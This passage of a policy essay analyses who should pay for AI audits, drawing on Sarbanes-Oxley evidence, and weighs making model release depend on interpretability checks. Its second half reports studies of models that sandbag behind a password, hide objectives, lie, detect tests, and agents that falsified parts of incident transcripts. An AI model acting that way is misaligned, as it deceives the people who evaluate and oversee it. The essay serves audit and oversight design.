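Shareholders of the largest developers would bear most of the cost of a yearly audit but would barely notice it, since even a $5 million audit is less than 0.01% of the biggest firms' revenue. Evaluators would earn more, because there are few of them and a new legal duty to hire them would raise demand.

Business customers have more at stake if the charge is per use. A company that can switch models in an afternoon can refuse a price increase, but one that has spent a year building its software around a single model probably can't. It will try to pass the cost on to its own customers, where the same formula applies.

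A developer can't raise prices to recover a per-token charge from free users, who pay nothing. If someone on the free tier uses two million tokens a month, a charge of $1 per million tokens costs the developer $2 a month. The developer would probably respond with lower usage limits, more advertising or a cheaper model. A levy on revenue would avoid this, because free use brings in no subscription revenue.

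Start-ups that build on other companies' models could pay twice, through higher token prices and for their own audit, if the law treats an adapted model as a new one. The European Commission's guidelines mostly avoid this, because they generally treat a company as the developer of a modified model only if the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original. An audit of the underlying model can also save start-ups money, because hundreds of them can show their customers the same report.

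A developer that publishes its model's weights may have no sales through which to pass on a per-use charge, and nobody can count how often people run their own copies. A government could charge the cloud companies that host the model, but users could then move to their own machines. A developer without sales has to pay a fixed audit fee from grants or the profits of another business. If it has neither, it may keep its next model private or not build it. Most of the loss then falls on people who would have used the model for free.

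Few academic groups train models anywhere near 10²⁶ operations, so the American laws seldom apply to them directly. But if a lower threshold brought them under the rules, a group with a three-year grant of $500,000 couldn't afford even the cheapest AAL-1 audit, at $300,000. Audits would also affect academics through wages, because auditors would recruit from the same small pool of researchers.

Countries without a testing institute get the published warnings from British and American tests for free. But they have no say in what the testers look for, so a model's safeguards may go untested in their languages. Requiring their own tests could leave these countries worse off, because a developer that makes $800,000 a year in a small country will leave if that country demands a $1 million audit. Accepting another country's audit and paying only for a short additional test in the local language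 would cost far less.

### What happened when American companies had to audit their controls

The best evidence on fixed compliance costs comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse. Section 404 requires a listed company's outside auditor to report on its internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. An AI audit serves a similar purpose. Companies began to comply in 2004, but regulators repeatedly postponed the rule for those with less than $75 million of shares held by outsiders, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

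Small companies paid much more for audits in proportion to their revenue than large ones did. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* cites a Government Accountability Office study in which companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion. These figures cover the whole audit, which would have taken a larger share of small companies' revenue even without Sarbanes-Oxley.

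Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, isolated the law's effect by comparing companies just above and below the $75 million line. Some companies might have shrunk on purpose to avoid the rule, so Iliev used their size in 2002, before the line existed, to predict which side they would be on. The rule made companies report their earnings more cautiously, but on balance it reduced the market value of small ones. Their shareholders therefore bore a cost, as the theory of fixed charges predicts.

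Coates and Srinivasan's *SOX after Ten Years* (2014) reports Iliev's finding that the rule raised audit fees by 86% in its first year, or about $528,000 for a company worth about $135 million. It warns against treating the first year as typical, because auditors and companies were still learning and some companies were fixing controls that earlier laws had already required. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion paid an average of $350,000 for this part of the audit.

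Other researchers doubt that the cost fell permanently. Jenny McCallen and three colleagues, writing on CLS Blue Sky Blog, estimated that from 2004 to 2015 small companies subject to the rule paid 50% more in audit fees than similar exempt ones. The difference narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then widened again when regulators began inspecting auditors' work on controls more closely. The researchers found no evidence that the extra audit made accounts more reliable.

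The increase has been smaller more recently. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. Some companies had already paid their auditors to help them prepare, so this figure leaves out part of the cost. AI audits may also be most expensive in their first few years, which is when lawmakers will hear the most complaints about them.

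### Staying small to stay exempt

An exemption with a sharp size limit gives companies a reason to stay under it. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) compared exempt companies with slightly larger ones that already had to comply, before and after the law. The law made exempt companies about 8.5 percentage points more likely to stay below the $75 million limit. They invested less and paid more cash to shareholders. They also released more bad news in the quarter when regulators measured their size, which would have lowered their share price and helped them stay under the limit.

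The effect was modest and short-lived. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, counted companies in yearly filings from 2003 to 2015 and found 151 more cases just below the threshold than the expected 1,121, an excess of about 13%. Nearly all of it came before 2010. This suggests the rule was a moderate burden, though the excess might also have been modest because companies found it expensive to stay small.

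Researchers also disagree about whether companies gave up real growth. Ewens, Xiao and Xu studied several such thresholds in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024). According to the Cato Institute's summary, published under the same title, companies near a threshold mostly replaced shares with debt and didn't change their operations. If so, the public lost less than Gao and colleagues' results suggest.

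Ewens and colleagues put the total cost of disclosure and governance rules at 4.1% of market value for the median listed company. The rules had more effect on whether private companies went public than on whether listed ones left the stock market, which fits the idea that a fixed cost mainly affects entry. But regulatory costs explain only 7.4% of the fall in new listings after 2000, according to the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. If fewer AI start-ups appear after an audit law passes, there may likewise be other causes, such as the price of chips.

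### The first product of a new kind

Some compliance costs are higher for the company that goes first. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first medical device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in American review than the devices that followed it. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because they had less money to keep operating while they waited.

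The technology's novelty explained little of the wait. Reviews became shorter after regulators published objective guidelines, which suggests that much of the delay came from companies and reviewers working out what evidence was needed. The first developer to submit a new kind of model, such as one that runs a laboratory by itself, could face the same problem. Writing the test before anyone applies would help developers, especially small ones.

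Lighter rules can also benefit customers. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) found that after the FDA relaxed its requirements for some established types of medical device, more companies entered the market, they produced more and better inventions, and the procedures that used the devices became cheaper. The increase in invention was largest among small and inexperienced companies. But regulators already knew the risks of those devices, which isn't true of a new frontier model.

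### Ways to spare small developers

Faveri and Auld (2023), in *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*, looked at audits of biofuels, food and data privacy and found that audit requirements could create barriers in every case. Governments have several ways to lower these barriers, but each moves the cost to someone else.

| Remedy | Who bears the cost instead | Main side effect |
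|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | People exposed to untested products | Companies near the limit may hold back |
| Fee waiver | Other fee payers, or taxpayers | Companies must still pay to produce the evidence |
| Fee scaled to company size | The assessor or its larger clients | Assessors may prefer large clients |
| Voucher | Taxpayers, or a common fund | Auditors may raise their prices |
| Shared test results | Whoever paid for the first test | Companies may wait for a rival to go first |

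A high revenue threshold gives few companies a reason to limit their growth to avoid an audit. Illinois sets its threshold at $500 million. If an audit costs $1 million and a company keeps 20% of its extra revenue as profit, it needs $5 million in extra revenue to cover the fee, so only companies within about 1% of the threshold would gain by staying under it. With a $50 million threshold, companies within about 10% of it would gain.

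Companies can also change the product to avoid the rules. People interviewed for *Navigating Medical Device Certification* described manufacturers in Europe removing features so that a device would fall into a less regulated class or escape certification. An AI developer could likewise stop training just below 10²⁶ operations.

More importantly, size thresholds can exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model. Twenty people could train an open-weight model further on virology data with little computing power and no revenue. A revenue threshold could also easily exempt the wrong companies. Since 2020, American financial regulators have excused many companies with revenue below $100 million from an audit of their internal controls, even if investors value them at hundreds of millions. That makes sense for a biotechnology company years away from its first sale, but the same rule in AI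 would exempt a well-funded laboratory until it began selling its model.

Exempting companies from the check itself also appears to make their accounts less reliable, though the evidence is mixed. According to GAO, 4.0% of the young companies that Congress had exempted made a serious correction to their accounts in a typical year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies subject to the rule. Young companies probably make more mistakes anyway. In 2011, Claims Journal reported that SEC staff saw no specific evidence that the savings from extending the exemption to companies of up to $250 million would justify weaker investor protection.

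A better rule for AI would require small developers to be audited but not to pay for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend at least an AAL-1 audit for any company whose systems are no more than a year behind the best, whatever its size. If ten small developers met that description, their audits would cost a total of $3 million to $6 million a year. Six large developers splitting that cost equally would each pay $0.5 million to $1 million a year.

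The FDA already waives its $4.6 million application fee for a company's first drug if the company has fewer than 500 employees and nothing on the market. It counts the employees of affiliated companies, so a large firm can't get the waiver through a small subsidiary. The waiver doesn't cover the cost of clinical trials. Similarly, an AI waiver that covered only an auditor's review could still leave the developer to pay for a $1.9 million laboratory trial.

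The EU's AI Act requires assessment fees for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and hiring tools, to be reduced for small firms in proportion to their size. The rule doesn't cover outside evaluation of frontier models. It could also give assessors a reason to serve small firms last, since the same work would pay less, unless someone else made up the difference.

Vouchers avoid that problem, since the auditor gets its full price. But if auditors are scarce, much of the money may go to them through higher prices. Suppose the government gives small developers vouchers worth $100,000 each toward a voluntary audit, the elasticity of supply is 0.5 and the elasticity of demand is 1.5. The formula for a charge also works for a subsidy, so developers keep 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1.5) = 25% of the benefit, or $25,000, and auditors get the other $75,000. Training more auditors would let developers keep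 a larger share.

Sharing test results saves the most when many companies use similar models. But each company may wait for another to pay, as with any public good, which adds to the disadvantage of going first that Stern found. American pesticide law deals with this by making later applicants compensate a company whose recent safety data they rely on. In AI, the results would also have to apply to the later company's model, and they may not, because a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

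### Those who create the risk and those who benefit

People who call a payment rule fair may mean that those who create a risk should pay, as under the polluter-pays principle, or that those who benefit from a product should pay to make it safe. Suppose three developers together need $10 million of testing. The first runs a popular chatbot that needs little testing, the second is a small company whose biology model needs a lot, and the third is a university group that gives its model away.

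| Developer | Share of users' total benefit | Testing its model needs | Bill if risk creators pay | Bill if users pay by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | 80% | $2 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Biology company | 5% | $6 million | $6 million | $0.5 million |
| University group | 15% | $2 million | $2 million | $1.5 million |

Charging risk creators could close the biology company. That would be the right result if its model isn't worth $6 million of testing to anyone, but not if the model helped find a drug that saved thousands of people who never paid the company anything. Charging by benefit would keep the company open, but the chatbot's users would pay $6 million toward tests of other people's models, and the biology company would have little reason to build something easier to check. Neither rule collects much from the university group, which has no sales, or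 from the people who download its model.

The answer changes again if "those who benefit" means the people the test protects. Testing whether a model can help someone build a virus protects almost everyone, including people who never use AI, so taxpayers would pay. Many people would find that unfair when a profitable company created the danger. Taxpayer funding is easier to defend when no levy can be collected from the developer.

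A legislature that wants developers to pay because they create the risk should prefer a fixed yearly fee to a charge on every token, because developers could pass most of a per-token charge on to customers.

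## Whether release should depend on interpretability results, and who should fund them

Researchers still disagree about which interpretability tools work, so a rule that makes release depend on the results is harder to justify than one based on capability evaluations. The disagreement also affects funding, because improving the tools and using them on a particular model are different jobs.

### What a check before release involves

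Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token it reads or writes. Ordinary customers never see these numbers, so the researchers need either the model's weights or a system at the developer's offices that runs the model and records its activations.

They also need tools made for that model. The simplest is a probe, a small program that learns from examples to recognize a pattern in the activations, such as one that distinguishes honest from dishonest replies. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many separate features, in the hope that each will match one concept. Every model arranges its activations differently, so researchers usually have to retrain their tools for each new model. Someone then has to interpret the results. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the output of the older tools as "complex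 objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret".

Anthropic's newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, produces ordinary sentences. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One part turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for a close match, measured as

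share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared distance of the real activations from their mean).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports descriptions that capture 60% to 80% of the variation in a model's activations. A dangerous pattern could be in the 20% to 40% they leave out.

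### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used this tool before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, and the cause wasn't clear from the replies. In one case, the tool's descriptions of the activations repeatedly identified the user's first language as Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts translated into English and paired with replies left in the original language.

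The tool also picked up signs that the model suspected it was being tested, even when nothing it wrote revealed this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't check a model's beliefs directly, but they found that the signs appeared more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often once the researchers had rewritten the tests to be more realistic.

The descriptions can get details wrong. Given a passage about a dynasty, the tool might name a king the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore looked for themes that recurred across neighboring tokens and confirmed their findings by other methods. In one check, they edited a description so that a planned rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the text back into an activation and added the difference to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

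This is good evidence that interpretability can explain a known fault and find some hidden ones. It is weaker evidence about what the tool misses, because Anthropic built the tool, ran the audit and chose which cases to publish. Anthropic found the language fault in an unfinished version, when correcting the training data could still help. A check that began only once the model was ready for release would have come too late for an easy repair.

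### What it costs

The best-known public figures for interpretability work come from Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. Making them took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, or about 6 × 10²² operations, and about 20 pebibytes of storage for recorded activations. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the computing would cost about $90,000. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing all the activations for one month would cost about $450,000, five times as much.

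Gemma 2 models are small. If the computing cost rose in proportion to size, the same coverage of a model 100 times as large would cost about $9 million. A check before release can cover much less. Anthropic's tool reads a single layer (one of a model's many stages of calculation), but it still requires training two near-copies of a frontier model, which is a large job. If each description is 300 tokens long and a million tokens cost $10, using the tool to describe every token in a 10,000-token transcript costs another $30, whereas a probe costs almost nothing to run.

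Staff time is easier to estimate. AISI ran a blind exercise in which a team of three or four people had 240 working hours to examine five models. At $150 an hour, that is $36,000, excluding the time they spent preparing their methods. A frontier model would take longer. Three researchers working for two months would cost $144,000 in wages, and doubling that for overheads and computing gives about $290,000. Eighteen releases a year, three from each of six developers, would then cost about $5 million.

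### How reliable the tools are

That exercise tested whether a team of investigators could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how an opposing team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and trained three harmless models to have odd habits, such as using double negatives. The investigators didn't know which was which. In the first 160 hours they used prompts, transcripts and probes, and classified one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would get two or three right. They missed one sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones.

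The probes did better than reading transcripts, and correctly identified one of the sandbagging models. But the double negatives also triggered them, and the investigators couldn't tell which detections to trust. In another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, the investigators got two out of five right. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so it didn't reliably show which models were sandbagging.

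For a dangerous-capability evaluation, restoring the ability may be enough, since the evaluator wants to know what the model can do. Evaluators need permission to train the model, but they don't need to understand its activations, which is a reason to give them deep access even if interpretability tools improve slowly. But the exercise was small, and the opposing team had deliberately trained its models to deceive. A model that learned to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch.

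An earlier exercise, in 2025, had a more encouraging result. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that investigators with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query it did not. The training data may have helped more than the weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave AI agents their tool and the same kind of deliberately misaligned model, and the agents could find the cause without the training data.

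Goyal and colleagues also trained probes to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. They scored each probe by how often it rated a random lie more suspicious than a random honest reply, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe could use | Training transcripts | Kind of lie | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies and word probabilities, but no internal layers | 3,000 | Familiar | 0.90 |
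| One internal layer as well | 100 | Familiar | 0.92 |
| One internal layer as well | 3,000 | Familiar | 0.98 |
| All the internal layers in the study | 3,000 | Familiar | 0.99 |
| All the internal layers in the study | 3,000 | New | 0.67 |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.67 is larger than it looks. If the scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and an auditor accepts false alarms on 5% of honest replies, the probe would catch about 95% of familiar lies but only about 15% of new ones. On one new kind of lie, in which a model deliberately chose a wrong answer, more internal access made the probes worse, perhaps because they had learned details peculiar to the training examples. An auditor can't know in advance which kind of lie a new model will tell.

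Ordinary questioning sometimes reveals as much about a model as interpretability tools do. *Pando* (2026) compared the two, giving both the same ten examples of a model's decisions. When the model explained itself truthfully, questioning matched or beat every interpretability tool. When it gave no explanation or a misleading one, some of the tools helped, especially those that trace which parts of the input most affect a decision. Interpretability may therefore be most useful when a model can't be trusted, but a report of interpretability results should also show what questioning alone would have found.

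Two competent auditors can also disagree. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined circuit discovery, which looks for the part of a network responsible for a behavior. It varied seven analytic choices, using only options from published work, and concluded that the evidence doesn't hold up under reasonable changes in method. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* similarly describes different teams using sparse autoencoders to map the same model and getting different results.

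Verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is harder than finding one. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls the verification problem "largely unsolved", even when everyone can inspect the weights.

The leading research teams have lowered their ambitions too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Certifying that a model is safe throughout would require close to complete understanding of it, and neither team now has that as its main goal.

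### For and against making release depend on the results

The best reason to require interpretability work is that other evaluation methods are getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Evaluators who rely on what a model writes will miss more as this continues. Interpretability has already helped restore one safety evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to notice when it was being tested, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind researchers, says that the ability to evaluate the model "broke, and interpretability researchers were able to fix it".

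The Hugging Face break-in is another reason for a rule. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Interpretability tools might not have explained such a long and complicated episode, but nobody had the chance to try them. A rule requiring developers to keep a working copy of any model involved in a serious incident would at least preserve the evidence.

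Supporters of a requirement also expect it to fund progress by creating demand. But at $290,000 a check, developers would spend only about $5 million a year, while Goodfire alone raised $150 million in February 2026. (The $150 million figure comes from the text of SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), which differs from the headline.) A requirement would have more effect on what researchers work on. Goodfire's investors are also paying for medical research and tools for designing models, and they have less reason to pay for finding dangers to people who aren't customers.

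However, a law could require a method that researchers are about to abandon. Lawmakers writing a test in 2024 might well have chosen sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported that these did worse than simple probes at recognizing harmful requests, and gave them lower priority. The field could change again soon. In October 2026, a Goodfire researcher estimated that roughly 90% of the units examined in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, which would make networks much easier to interpret than most researchers had believed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work an important advance but thinks some of the excitement went too far. A release condition could also delay a finished model until a suitable tool exists, as some drugs have been delayed for lack of a companion diagnostic.

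A pass mark would also give developers a reason to pick the analysis that makes their model look safest. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of looking safe under any one reasonable analysis. If a developer can try seven independent analyses and submit the most favorable, the chance that at least one makes the model look safe is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. Registering the method in advance would prevent this, but developers could still train the model until a known probe no longer detected deception. That training might remove the deception or only make it harder to detect.

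### Requiring a report instead of a pass

A law could instead require developers to give qualified researchers access to the model and publish a report, without making release depend on what the researchers find. The two rules can be compared using the invented example from the discussion of release conditions, in which 1% of models would cause $50 billion of harm and wrongly stopping a safe model costs $1 billion. Suppose an interpretability test catches 15% of harmful models, the rate given above for unfamiliar lies, and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

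Making release depend on passing the test would avert $75 million of expected harm. It would cost about $190 million if it delayed release by two weeks. If it caused no delay, it would cost about $50 million, almost all of it from stopping safe models, leaving a net benefit of about $25 million. The requirement is therefore worth having only if the work fits into time the developer would have taken anyway.

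A report that caused no delay would cost only its $290,000 fee, plus whatever the developer spent investigating false alarms. If those investigations were cheap, the report would do more good than even a pass mark that caused no delay, as long as developers acted on more than about a third of the correct warnings. If they ignored nearly all of those warnings, the pass mark would be better. A much more accurate test would also strengthen the case for a pass mark.

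The report rule therefore needs some way to make warnings hard to ignore. A suspicious interpretability reading would not block release by itself, but it could oblige the developer to run a different kind of test, such as training the model on one correct answer to see whether its score jumps. If that test confirmed a serious danger, it could justify holding the model back under whatever rules apply to capability evaluations.

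The report should also state how long the researchers had, which tools they tried, what they would have found just by questioning the model, and how often their tools caught faults deliberately planted in a copy. Developers could conceal very little with an attractive diagram if they had to print the tool's false-alarm rate beside it. Researchers would also need to report negative and contradictory results, or the developer could show the public only the clearest diagrams.

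Limited access can still be useful. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection study, most of the benefit came from the internal layer closest to the output, and deeper layers added 0.01 or less on average. One of the four models, Mistral, was an exception. In a separate study of small classifiers, deeper access helped auditors notice when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A law that fixed one level of access for every purpose would give some auditors too little and others more than they need. The sandbagging exercise suggests that a separate right to train a copy of the model is also worth including.

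Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a stricter system, with mandatory tests by government or licensed outsiders and a regulator that could block a release. According to Mathur's summary in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the plan also includes embedded evaluators with employee-like access. None of its five principles requires an interpretability result, so the plan is compatible with using interpretability tools to guide other tests.

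### Who should pay

Developers already have good reasons to pay for interpretability work on their own models. Finding the faulty training data in Opus 4.6 made the model a better and safer product. They have less reason to pay for evidence that their tools fail, or to publish results that embarrass them.

Developers tend to buy interpretability work for their own use, as Goodfire's work at OpenAI shows. Goodfire's help with training is mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire also plans to publish some findings. Mother Jones called the terms of the Goodfire agreement the vaguest of OpenAI's four autumn agreements. The work is useful engineering but a poor template for an independent check, because nobody has asked Goodfire to say publicly whether a model is safe.

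Goodfire also has ties to OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* lists among Goodfire's investors in 2025. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* puts the investment at $1 million. The sum is small, but the FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests would probably still prevent Anthropic from hiring Goodfire for its yearly audit. Goodfire reportedly hopes to sell its technology to several developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with all of them. Conflicts like these will be hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists unless somebody pays to train more.

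Work that all developers can use is a public good, like new capability tests, so a levy on them is a suitable way to fund it. The levy could pay for blind exercises like AISI's, in which one team hides faults and another looks for them. If the hiding team works as many hours as the searching team, each exercise costs about $72,000 in wages. Ten a year would cost $720,000, or $120,000 for each of six developers, and would show how often each tool fails. But if the developers controlled the levy, they might spend it on tools that improve their products and neglect tests that could embarrass them.

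Public grants are better for research that might show a popular method doesn't work. Goyal and colleagues had a research grant, and their study reported both good and bad results for probes. Cash alone won't buy enough, since a three-year grant of $500,000 would barely cover one month's storage of activations on the scale of Gemma Scope. Governments could also offer storage and time on public computers, so that a university wouldn't have to spend most of its grant on rented chips.

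General methods and model-specific checks need different payers partly because only the methods are easy to share. Developers publish some methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to read the concepts in a model's middle layers, and they released the code and trained tools publicly. Anthropic has also published natural language autoencoders for open models. It could hardly publish one for Claude, because both parts of the tool start as copies of the model and would reveal much of what Anthropic keeps secret.

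Researchers therefore have to check Claude on systems that Anthropic controls, and the results mostly concern Claude. The developer should pay for the check, including computing, secure access and staff time. If the public is to rely on the report, a common fund could choose the researchers and bill the developer. Grants and a levy would pay for the methods the researchers bring.

Open-weight models are an exception, since anyone can examine them once they are public. Grants could pay for that work when the developer has no money. But the researchers would need the weights before publication for their findings to affect the decision to release.
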